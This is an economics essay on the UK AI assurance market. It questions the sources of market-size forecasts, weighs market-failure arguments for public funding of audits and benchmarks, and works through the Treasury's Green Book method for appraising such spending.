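The figures from Gartner, Dell'Oro and Forrester make Juniper's $276 billion forecast for AI assurance look very unlikely. They can't disprove it, because Gartner and Dell'Oro cover only security and Forrester covers only off-the-shelf governance software. Forrester expects governance software to take 7% of all AI software spending in 2030, which implies a total of about $226 billion, less than Juniper's figure for assurance alone. Juniper's figure is also almost three-quarters of the $372.8 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on all information security in 2030, as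 reported by the Software Strategies Blog.

The starting estimates are also inconsistent. Frontier put the UK market at £1.01 billion (about $1.3 billion) in 2024. If Juniper's global figure of $1.6 billion for 2023 measured the same thing, the UK would have had most of the world's assurance industry. The department claims only that the UK market is larger than the American, German and French ones relative to the size of each economy. More likely, Frontier counted a lot of advice, training and developers' own testing that Juniper did not treat as technology, so a chart should not combine the two series.

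### How $276 billion became £18 billion

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote their paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, and the UK Day One Project, which develops policies for government. They wanted to show what the UK could gain by investing in assurance technology, so they needed a British share of the global figure. They borrowed one from cyber security, where they put the UK's share of the world market in 2022 at around 8.5%:

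$276 billion × 8.5% ≈ $23.5 billion ≈ £18 billion

Using a related industry as a guide is a reasonable way to make a rough estimate. But the cyber security share is a little uncertain, because it divides UK revenue from one data series by world revenue from another, and the two may not define the industry in the same way. The $276 billion figure for the world market is a much bigger problem. If the market is a tenth of that size, the UK's revenue falls to £1.8 billion even if the 8.5% is exactly right. The same share of Forrester's $15.8 billion is about £1 billion.

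The authors acknowledge that the return is difficult to predict, though they mention only that the UK's share could turn out higher.

The £18 billion and the government's £18.8 billion are close by coincidence, so the first doesn't support the second. The £18 billion is the yearly revenue of UK companies in 2030, while the government's figure is GVA, a narrower measure, in 2035. On the government's higher path, the UK market's GVA in 2030 would be only about £5 billion.

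### Slips in later accounts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that, according to the roadmap, the UK industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035. Reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would require growth of 63% a year instead of 30%. They may have taken the date from the $276 billion forecast, which runs to 2030 and appears shortly before in their article.

The unit has changed too. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, describes the £1.01 billion of GVA as revenue. The mistake is understandable, because the executive summary of the 2024 study says only that the firms are "generating" that amount. But it understates the firms' sales, since revenue is normally higher than GVA.

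Juniper's name disappeared as its $276 billion forecast was repeated. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways credit the firm in their paper, *Assuring Growth*, but the summary on their institute's website attributes the figure to "new modeling". Karner and colleagues cite the paper and write that "modelling has suggested" the figure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to the institute's summary. By then, a reader would think the number came from a policy institute and would have no reason to ask whether whoever produced it invests in assurance companies.

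### Did the industry grow up around AISI?

The change to the job count is more important, because the jobs are now linked to AISI. Frontier's work for the department put employment in UK AI assurance at 12,572. In July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that an industry employing more than 12,500 people "has spun up around AISI". In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly credited the jobs to an ecosystem that emerged around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

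The dates make this hard to believe, though if true it would be strong evidence that public money had created an industry. The government founded AISI in November 2023, and Karner and colleagues date Frontier's assessment to May 2024. An institute with about 30 researchers would have had to generate more than 12,000 jobs in six months. Frontier also based its forecast on five years of earlier growth, so the market existed well before AISI. At 18% annual growth, the market would have been worth about £850 million the year before the estimate.

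The types of firm don't support the claim either. Specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The other 215 firms have only about 500 jobs between them, or two or three each. Developers need to test their products whether or not AISI exists. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where AISI does not concentrate its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank where Cavanaugh held a fellowship in summer 2026, as an example of the ecosystem, but its staff are not among the 12,572 because the department's count excludes research organisations.

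The best evidence for a sudden expansion is the number of specialist firms. A government study in 2023 found 17, and Frontier found 84. Some of that increase is probably real, but some may reflect differences in how the two studies searched. AI was also booming at the time, which would have created work for assurers anyway.

AISI may well have helped a smaller group of companies that test frontier models. Apollo Research, for instance, saved months of work by adopting Inspect. To know how many jobs AISI has created, someone would have to count the firms that depend on its tools, grants or contracts, and ask what they would have done without that support.

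### The £400 billion precedent

In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan gave a much larger forecast, that AI could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. Parliament got an answer about the source of this figure only after the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked in October 2026 what evidence lay behind it. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First.

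Public First had written that AI could create more than £400 billion in value "under the right conditions". Google sells AI, and its connection to the report was not hidden, since the report was public. But a figure carries more authority in a government plan than in a company's publication.

The government has since made its own estimate that AI adoption and investment in data could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, equivalent to £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030. Its central estimate is £120 billion, less than a third of the earlier £400 billion. Narayan called the new estimates "hugely uncertain" and did not formally withdraw the earlier figure.

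The change matters for assurance because forecasts for the sector depend on how quickly people take up AI. In 2024 the department supported its optimism about assurance with a prediction that the UK AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, which it attributed to an American trade body. UK AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion in 2024. If the wider AI forecasts are too high, an assurance forecast that relies on them probably is too.

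### Why the size of the sector is not a return

Even if the UK assurance market reaches £18.8 billion in 2035, the government could not claim that sum, or just the increase since 2024, as the return on its spending.

Part of the growth would have happened anyway. Frontier's £6.53 billion forecast assumes that the market carries on much as before, so the return on a programme should include only the growth above that level that the programme caused. Crediting the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund with the whole £12.3 billion gap between the two forecasts would imply an absurd return of more than £1,100 a year for every pound. It would assume that the fund alone had removed every barrier to using AI in Britain.

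People who work in assurance could otherwise work elsewhere. GVA per job was about £80,000 in the assurance market in 2024 and about £137,000 in the AI sector as a whole. These averages come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough. If a programme drew an engineer from a typical AI job into a typical assurance job, the assurance sector would grow by about £80,000, but the economy's measured output would fall by about £57,000. The move could still be worthwhile if the engineer prevented a serious accident.

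Sector forecasts also leave out much of what public money is best placed to provide. For example, Inspect has no sales to count because AISI gives it away.

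## Why might private firms pay for too little assurance?

The UK assurance market could still be too small without public money, even if it is already growing by about 18% a year. Economists call it a market failure when firms acting in their own interest spend less on something than would be best for everyone. This could happen in assurance because rivals can copy safety research, people outside the firm suffer much of the harm, buyers struggle to tell good assurance from bad, and the firm being assessed often pays the assessor.

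### Rivals can copy the research

Suppose an AI developer pays doctors to write 500 difficult questions that reveal when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the developer publishes the questions, its rivals can use them for free to test their own products. If it keeps them secret, each rival has to pay its own doctors to write a similar set. Either way, the developer earns only part of what the questions could be worth to society, so it has less reason to pay for them.

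*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this duplication is already common. Because public tests are inadequate, each company pays for its own human reviewers, attack testing and monitoring, and little of what one company learns reaches the others. The paper calls the total cost enormous but does not estimate it.

Developers have some reason to share their safety research. A serious accident at one AI company could damage customers' trust in all of them, so a developer may want its rivals to copy its safeguards. But it would still prefer that a rival pay for the research.

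### Outsiders suffer the harm

Firms have less reason to prevent harm that is widely spread, arrives late or is hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One of its examples is AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, but they may not be the developer's customers, and the harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. A test that led the developer to block such images might be worth far more to the victims than to the developer, but the developer decides whether to commission it.

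Competition makes firms even less willing to pay for assurance, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

Many other harms do fall on the customer. A hospital whose mammography software flags too many healthy women has to pay for the extra reviews, so it has a good reason to test the software.

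### Buyers cannot judge the service

A company that buys an audit can rarely repeat the work to see whether the auditor did it well. Suppose a careful audit costs £50,000 and a superficial one costs £5,000, and both produce a similar certificate. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will tend to choose the cheaper one, and careful auditors will lose business or become less thorough. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect the same problem among AI developers, since a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less.

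A recent case in cyber security may be an extreme example of this problem. Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses their security controls. In March 2026 anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that automates the process, of fabricating reports. They had examined 494 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve also allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable for the consequences.

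These are only allegations, but if they are true, hundreds of companies either didn't notice that their reports were almost worthless or didn't much mind. A company may want a SOC 2 report mainly to close a sale, and a poor report can do that as well as a good one until somebody looks closely. Three months later, Matt Kelly's *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (2026) urged company boards to question cheap SOC reports.

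### The firm under test pays the tester

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that tested changes to this arrangement.

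The experiment covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation. For 233 of these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the audits, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although actual emissions were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because there is a legal limit and a second inspector can repeat the measurement.

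Philanthropy and the developers themselves fund the organisations that assess frontier models, according to Brundage and colleagues. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That rule would be difficult to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

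Developers can put pressure on assessors through access as well as money. They decide who can test their next model, so an assessor may soften its criticism to keep its access. AISI also depends on developers for access, so public funding removes only part of the conflict of interest.

### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety a market would provide without regulation. For example, one company might provide a language model that several competing travel agencies use to answer customers' questions. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The provider and the agencies can both make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data.

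They make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to invest in further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

Apart from the provider's fee, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

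In this formula, *a* is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs that more training could prevent. *k* is the amount of safety data the agency has, and *n* is the amount the provider has. The provider's data is less relevant to travel bookings, so the exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces its value. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the agency's. The exponent β determines how quickly the preventable accident costs fall as the data grows. If β is 0.5, the agency needs four times as much data to halve them.

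The agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking business from other agencies, which is no gain to the industry. Suppose there are five agencies, and their services score 0.5 for similarity on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. For every £1 of profit that an agency gains by reducing its accident costs, its rivals together lose about 57p. All five have the same incentive, so they spend more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

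They are not necessarily spending too much, because industry profit leaves out what customers gain when costs fall. When Tsoy counts customers' gains from trade as well as profits, the agencies overspend only if there are enough of them and their services are similar enough. In the example with five agencies, they spend slightly too little. More competition also doesn't always mean more safety, because as the number of agencies grows, each has fewer sales to protect and invests less.

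By contrast, the provider's safety data helps every agency at once, but the provider earns from this only through fees. It negotiates those fees after it has spent the money, and each agency keeps part of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half the benefit and bears the whole cost. With ρ at 0.5, it would invest only a quarter of what would maximise industry profit, as long as the agencies were still doing some training of their own. The agencies would be better off as a group if they paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

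The provider may invest too much for the industry's profits, rather than too little. This can happen if it invests so much that the agencies stop training the model themselves, because its fees then reflect how much each agency wants to beat the others.

The model covers smaller errors, such as bad advice or offensive language, and excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that errors become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows, and that companies pay for their accidents through fines or lost business. A biological attack planned with the help of AI would fit neither assumption, because the damage could far exceed what the companies could pay.

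In Tsoy's model, "safety investment" means training data rather than audits, and Tsoy does not compare the model with what real companies spend. But an audit of the provider's AI system, like the provider's data, could help every client at once. That is a reason to suspect that providers commission too few audits, though Tsoy's model does not prove it.

### Which parts are public goods?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI gets cheaper and does more of the world's work, people's time to check it will become the scarce resource. A firm that deploys AI without checking it gains immediately, while other people may bear much of the harm later. They want governments to pay for certified datasets, records of how AI performs in each sector, standard testing software and common audit formats. Otherwise, they expect companies to keep their records of failures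 to themselves and repeat one another's mistakes.

But the same paper advises investors to buy into companies that own such records, because competitors can't easily copy them. One of its examples is a payments company that recognises fraud faster than a newcomer would because it has dealt with years of fraud cases. If an owner can keep others out and profit from doing so, the records are not a public good, and the owner has a good reason to collect them. The main problem may then be that too few people can use the records, and requiring firms to share them might help more than a subsidy. But firms might then look less hard for failures, since they would have to report any they found.

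Esposito and Zhang make a similar argument about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Once the leading models can answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions, their scores no longer show which model is better. Models overtook human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction. Anyone who funds a benchmark therefore has to keep paying for new questions.

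Good replacement benchmarks are expensive because few experts know both their own subject and how AI systems tend to fail. Esposito and Zhang analyse pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The professionals earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That supports the claim that these experts are scarce, but it does not show that companies spend too little on benchmarks.

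Esposito and Zhang offer a short proof of why private firms might spend too little on benchmarks. Let V be the value of a valid benchmark to society and C the cost of producing it. Society does best when V − C is as large as possible. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV − C. If α is 0.25, the producer stops spending at the point where another £1 would still bring society £4 of benefit.

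The logic is sound, but it applies to most products, since few sellers capture all the value of what they sell. The case for public funding is strong only if α is low. Esposito and Zhang do not measure α, and they list its size as a question for future research.

Esposito and Zhang call a frontier benchmark a public good, but they also argue that its current questions must stay secret so that developers cannot train on them. Secret questions are easy to withhold from people who do not pay, and each use risks exposing them, so the benchmark's methods and scores are closer to true public goods than its questions are. Esposito and Zhang want an independent, publicly funded body to protect the questions and publish how it chooses them, who writes them and when it retires them.

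Independence is a separate argument for public benchmarks. A developer gains if a benchmark measures what its models do well, and it gains more when regulators and customers take the scores seriously. Private firms may therefore produce too many flattering tests and too few demanding ones.

| Component | Can many people use it without wearing it out? | Can the owner exclude people who do not pay? | Case for public money |
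|---|---|---|---|
| Published test methods and audit formats | Yes | No | Strong |
| Published scores and findings | Yes, until they are out of date | No | Strong |
| Current test questions | No, because use may expose them | Yes | Moderate, mainly for independence |
| Records of failures | Yes | Yes | Moderate, though sharing rules may do more |
| Experts' time | No | Yes | Weak, unless the results are public |

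### The government's diagnosis

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's roadmap names four barriers to third-party assurance: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation.

The department accepts that buyers have little information about the quality of AI assurance. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

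Assurance firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. A small firm may hesitate to train an auditor whom a competitor could then hire away. The shortage may be worst in frontier AI, where Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff.

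Assessors may lack access to information because the company under assessment wants to protect trade secrets, prioritizes launching the product, or has poor records. The company may also fear that sharing too much would expose its system to attack.

The roadmap comes closest to describing a market failure in its discussion of innovation. It states that "market incentives for investment in this area are currently weak" and that developers and assurers have few places to do research together. The department does not explain why the incentives are weak or estimate how much investment is missing.

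Some of these barriers may exist only because the industry is young. Standards and training courses take time to appear in any new field, and some would probably appear without public money.

The barriers listed in the roadmap also mostly concern supply, but weak demand may be just as important. The UK government's 2024 market study found that many buyers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied to them or the value of assurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, reaches a similar conclusion in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, and finds that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. In a related article, it reports that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service. More auditors and better tools will not help much if customers do not ask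 for this kind of work.

One way to increase demand without new regulation is to make assurance a recognised profession, so that buyers value its qualifications. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in a report, covered by Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, that organisations would first have to agree on definitions and practices. Nobody can charge for a shared definition, so even a plan that relies on the market may need someone to fund this work.

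### The case against public funding

The simplest objection is that reliable products make money. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can find faults before they cause expensive incidents, reassure business customers, provide evidence in court and help a developer win contracts. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have an interest in persuading developers of this, but the benefits are plausible. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model also invest in safety without a regulator requiring it.

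This objection is strong for faults that annoy or injure customers, but weaker when the victim has no dealings with the company, as with fake intimate images.

Customers also pay for evidence. Vanta, which sells software that helps companies show they meet security standards, had about $220 million in annual recurring revenue when it raised funding in 2025, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*. Sacra, an investment research firm, expects AI governance to be Vanta's next big market. It also reports that the Delve affair is helping established suppliers, because Delve's customers have to get new certificates. So the market can punish a supplier once people suspect it of cheating. But in this case the suspicion began with a leaked spreadsheet, and if the allegations are true, buyers had been accepting the reports until then.

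A different worry is that public money will replace private money. Tsoy's model shows how this could happen. Suppose each travel agency wants safety training worth 1,000 of its own data points, and the provider's data is worth 200, so the agency adds 800. If the government pays the provider to raise its contribution to 500, each agency cuts its own from 800 to 500, and the chatbot is no safer than before.

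The subsidy would still have some value, because the agencies would save money and the provider's data would serve all of them. But it would make the chatbot safer only if the provider's contribution rose above 1,000. A subsidy for the agencies' own training would work better, because it would make them want more than 1,000.

Public testing could also replace private spending. If a government body tests a model for free, the developer may skip a private test it would otherwise have bought. Published measurement methods are less likely to have this effect, because few firms would have paid for them on their own. They could even increase private spending by making audits easier to compare and therefore more useful to buyers.

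Governments may also choose badly. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on them alone for expertise, capacity and speed. A department could easily keep paying for a benchmark after it had become too easy for the best models, or promote a testing method that soon proved poor.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying the methods that assurers use, but decided that the market was not ready, because good practice is still changing and a certificate might suggest agreement where there is none. It also had evidence from cyber security, where certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost.

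Public ownership would not protect a benchmark from lobbying either. Esposito and Zhang's argument about influence applies to any benchmark whose designers listen to developers, and a public body would probably have to listen to them. The body could refuse to employ anyone with a financial interest in an AI company, but many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of these experts would leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest that an audit's leader should own no shares in the company under review, and that other team members should declare any they own.

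## How would one calculate the economic return?

To calculate the return on an assurance programme, officials have to estimate how the country would do with and without it, then compare the difference with the cost. UK departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* when they propose significant spending. Its definition of a benefit covers the health, security and wellbeing of UK residents as well as their income.

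### How the Treasury's method works

As an invented example, suppose a department is considering spending £1 million on a shared test of chest-scan software, which 66 hospital trusts could use instead of running their own checks. Each trust would save £40,000 of staff time. Multiplying that saving by 66 gives a return of £2.64 for every £1 spent, but officials following the Treasury's rules would calculate about half that.

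The calculation would start with a comparison case, which the Treasury calls business as usual. In this case, hospitals and firms still pursue their own goals with the money they already have. If 16 of the trusts would have pooled their checks anyway, their savings are "deadweight", and only the £2 million saved by the other 50 trusts counts as a benefit of the scheme. In the Treasury's example of additionality, which fits assurance closely, the benefits of a proposal to help an industry grow should include only what it adds to productivity beyond existing market trends.

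Officials must normally count the time of the people who run the shared test as a cost, and cannot count their jobs as a benefit. This is because they must assume "full displacement", meaning that everyone who takes a new job leaves another one where they would have been doing something useful. A department that wants to claim extra employment needs compelling evidence and the approval of its chief economist. Officials must also leave out the extra spending that follows when public money raises people's incomes, because almost any public spending has this effect.

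Departments tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, which the Treasury calls optimism bias. They have to correct for it, preferably using the errors in their past forecasts. If similar schemes had cost 20% more than planned and saved 20% less, a department would raise a forecast cost of £1 million to £1.2 million and cut forecast savings of £2 million to £1.6 million.

Finally, officials discount benefits and costs that arrive later, since people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. After removing inflation, they calculate the present value of a benefit that arrives in *t* years:

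present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount rate, *r*, was 3.5% for more than 20 years. In September 2026 Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would cut it to 3%. The chancellor confirmed the cut in the October Budget, according to the University of York (2026). A benefit of £1,000 in ten years' time now has a present value of £744, up from £709. If the trusts' savings arrive after one year, their present value is £1.55 million.

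| Step | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's claim | £2.64m | £1.00m | £2.64 |
| Leave out trusts that would have pooled their checks anyway | £2.00m | £1.00m | £2.00 |
| Correct for optimism | £1.60m | £1.20m | £1.33 |
| Discount savings by one year at 3% | £1.55m | £1.20m | £1.29 |

The last figure, £1.29, is the benefit-cost ratio, which is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. The Treasury forbids officials to reject a scheme just because its ratio is below a fixed number. Even a ratio below 1 can be good value if the scheme has important benefits that nobody can put a price on. National security is the Treasury's main example, and officials usually assess defence spending by asking which option achieves the goal at the lowest cost. They could assess much of AISI's work the same way.

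Officials also calculate switching values, the points at which a scheme stops being worthwhile. The shared test pays for itself only if at least 39 of the 50 additional trusts use it. A switching value is often more useful than the ratio, because a department can ask the trusts whether they would use the test.

Two other rules affect assurance in particular. Benefits to people outside the UK normally don't count, so officials would leave out the time that Inspect saves the US government. Officials also don't have to show that each part of a larger programme pays for itself. The Treasury compares this to a new railway, where the signals have no value without the track and trains. If ministers have already decided to put AI into hospitals, officials could treat testing as part of that programme and look for the best way to do it.

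The discount rate could be lower still for some safety work. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, built the 3% rate by starting with 2% for a risk-free benefit and adding 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. But projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as pandemic preparations, are worth most when things go badly. For these they recommended a rate of 1.5%, at which £1,000 in ten years is worth £862 today. AISI's work on biological weapons seems a reasonable candidate for this rate, while a test of mammography software does not.

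### What public research returns

Officials have few past results for a new kind of programme, so they may have to use evidence from similar spending. The nearest large body of evidence is on public research and development (R&D). Kendall (2025), then the science secretary, told a committee of MPs that every £1 of civil public R&D produces £8 of net economic benefits in the long run.

That estimate draws on three kinds of evidence: how much public R&D raises productivity, how much private R&D it encourages, and what the extra private R&D produces. The UK government's main source for the effect on productivity is Frontier Economics' *Returns to Public R&D* (2024). Frontier found an average return of 40% six years after the investment, so £100 million of public R&D eventually makes private firms about £40 million a year more productive.

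Frontier Economics' *Boosting productivity* estimated this return from industry data on public R&D and private productivity. According to the paper, the data were more recent and detailed than in earlier work and covered the slow growth after the financial crisis. But cause and effect are hard to establish with this kind of evidence. If governments tend to fund research in industries that were going to do well anyway, the estimate will be too high.

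The delay greatly affects the value of the return. Suppose £1 of public research produces nothing for five years and then 40p a year. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits up to the tenth year are worth £1.58. To reach £8, the benefits would have to last for decades or come partly from extra private research. The Treasury's standard appraisal period is the first year plus ten more, but departments can agree a longer one with the Treasury for research.

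Other studies find high returns too, though they measure different things. Dimos and Vorley (2023), in *Understanding the Return on Investment of Innovate UK*, studied grants that the government's innovation agency gave to businesses between 2008 and 2019. Using data from thousands of firms, they estimated how much the recipients would have spent on R&D without a grant. They then counted the returns on both the grants and the extra private spending, which came to £6.21 of value added for every £1 of public money. About £3.70 of this went to the recipients and £2.50 to the rest of the economy.

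The UK government's review *Science and innovation* (2014) found that each £1 of government spending returned 20p to 50p a year in perpetuity, and that the return to society was normally two or three times the private return. Frontier Economics' *Understanding the returns to R&D* combined almost 900 estimates and put the average private return at about 20% a year. Multiplying that by two or three gives a return to society of 40–60% a year, which is at least consistent with Frontier's later result for public R&D.

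Innovation Growth Lab's *Unpacking the social impact of R&D investments* gives a wider range of £5 to £20 of social value per £1. The lab asked researchers in its network to send in evidence, and 24 of them submitted 32 papers. Researchers with striking results may have been more likely to respond, so the range is probably less reliable than one from a systematic review.

| Estimated return on £1 | Source | What it covers |
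|---|---|---|
| 20p–50p a year | UK government, 2014 | Public spending on science and innovation |
| 40p a year, after six years | Frontier Economics, 2024 | Public R&D, through private firms' productivity |
| £6.21 in total | Dimos and Vorley | Innovate UK grants to businesses |
| £8 in total, after costs | Kendall | Civil public R&D in the long run |
| £5–£20 in total | Innovation Growth Lab | Studies that researchers submitted |

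The economists Jones and Summers avoid tracing who benefits from each project by looking at the whole economy. Transport Scotland's *Summary of findings* explains that their calculation combines R&D spending, productivity growth and the discount rate. With round numbers, it works roughly like this. Suppose a country spends 3% of its income on R&D, and each year's research permanently raises income by 1%. At a 3% discount rate, a permanent 1% rise is worth a third of a year's income. That is 11 times the cost:

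(0.01 ÷ 0.03) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 11

This estimate includes every spillover within the economy, but it assumes that R&D causes all productivity growth. If half the growth came from better education or management, the return would be about £5.50 per £1. The result also depends on the discount rate. At the old rate of 3.5%, the return would have been £9.50 instead of £11.

### Private money drawn in

Ministers often defend research spending by pointing to the private investment that follows it. *DSIT confirms long-term R&D funding for UK research agencies* (Henry Royce Institute, 2025) cites government analysis that each £1 of public R&D draws in £2 of private investment on average. The government has set a higher target for its R&D Missions Accelerator Programme, in which £500 million of public money is meant to attract £1.5 billion, but the target is not evidence of what the programme will achieve.

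The £2 of private money is a cost, because a company that spends it on research can't spend it on something else. The country gains only if the research is worth more than it cost. Suppose £1 of public money and £2 of private money together produce £9 of benefits. The benefit-cost ratio is 3, because society has spent £3. The Treasury also lets officials subtract the private cost from the benefits and divide by the public cost alone, which gives (9 − 2) ÷ 1 = 7. Both ratios are correct, but a reader could draw the wrong conclusion by comparing two programmes whose ratios were calculated differently.

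Kendall also told MPs that in the six years after a firm's first R&D grant, its employment grows by 21% and its turnover by 23%, relative to similar firms that got no support. This is good evidence that grants help the recipients. It is weaker evidence of a gain to the country, because the new staff probably left other jobs and some of the new sales may have come from competitors. Grant winners may also have had better ideas than the unsupported firms.

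### Why the average may not fit assurance

The return of £8 per £1 is an average over civil research of all kinds, and assurance differs from most of that research in several ways. Multiplying the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund by eight, to get £88 million, would therefore not be a reliable estimate of its benefit.

Assurance tools may go out of date sooner than new materials or medical treatments, which can remain useful for decades. A test for AI models may become too easy within two years, but testers can start using a new tool within months. Suppose an assurance project also returns 40p a year for each £1, but the returns start after one year and last for only three. The total return is worth £1.13, far below £8. Measurement methods may last much longer than individual tests, which is one reason to prefer them when public money is short.

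Much of AISI's work is also closer to inspection than to research. When its staff look for jailbreaks in a new model, the main result is a list of flaws in that model. This may be very valuable, but studies of how research spreads between industries are poor evidence of its value. Those studies are more relevant to Inspect and to AISI's work on testing methods, which other people can build on.

Some of the benefit will go abroad, where the Treasury's method does not count it. When AISI helps an American developer improve a safeguard, for example, users everywhere gain. Foreign research also helps Britain, but a department can't claim that as a return on its own spending.

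A shortage of staff could also limit the return. Frontier AI auditing has so few specialists that a large, sudden increase in funding might mostly raise their pay or move them from one organisation to another. The first £10 million could therefore achieve much more per pound than the last £100 million of a billion-pound programme. Studies of average returns can't show at what level of spending the return per pound would start to fall.

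The average might also be too low for assurance, because Frontier measured productivity in private firms. That measure would miss most of the benefit to a woman who avoids a needless recall after breast screening. It would also miss the benefit of preventing an attack.

### How much would the industry have to grow?

Since the average return on research is a doubtful guide, another approach is to calculate how much a programme would have to achieve to cover its costs. This threshold is called a switching value, and in the first example it was 39 trusts.

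Under the government's lower forecast, the UK assurance industry's gross value added would rise by about 18.5% a year to £6.53 billion in 2035. The total from 2026 to 2035 would be £34.2 billion, with a present value of £28.9 billion at the new 3% discount rate.

Only part of any extra output is a gain to the country. Suppose, as a starting point, that the part is a tenth. Assurance produces about £80,000 of GVA per job, so a tenth means that the average worker who joins the industry would have produced £72,000 elsewhere. The country gains the £8,000 difference. (This is a simplification, because GVA also depends on equipment and software.) The share of the industry's output that a programme must cause is then:

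share = cost ÷ (0.1 × £28.9 billion)

A £1 billion programme would break even only if it caused 35% of the industry's forecast output over the decade. A £3 billion programme would have to cause 104%, which is impossible on this forecast. An £11 million fund would have to cause just under 0.4%.

The tenth is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it:

| Part of extra output that is a national gain | What the worker would have produced elsewhere | £11m fund | £1bn programme | £3bn programme |
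|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £76,000 | 0.8% | 69% | Impossible |
| 10% | £72,000 | 0.4% | 35% | Impossible |
| 25% | £60,000 | 0.15% | 14% | 42% |
| 50% | £40,000 | 0.08% | 7% | 21% |

The lower rows would require assurance firms to recruit people from much less productive work. That could happen if the programme trained them for it, and the Treasury accepts better skills as a way to raise productivity. But many assurance workers need to understand machine learning, and the average job in the wider AI sector produces more than the average assurance job. If most recruits came from that sector, the result would be a national loss, and no programme could break even in this way.

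The calculation also assumes that the government spends all the money in 2026, that the programme has its full effect immediately, and that the benefits stop after 2035. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time for the £1 billion programme, keeping the national gain at a tenth.

| Change | Share of the industry's output needed |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Use the old discount rate of 3.5% | 36% |
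| Spread the spending evenly over ten years | 30% |
| Include 2036, as a standard ten-year appraisal would | 29% |
| Delay the programme's effect until 2029 | 42% |
| Raise costs by 20% and cut benefits by 20% | 52% |

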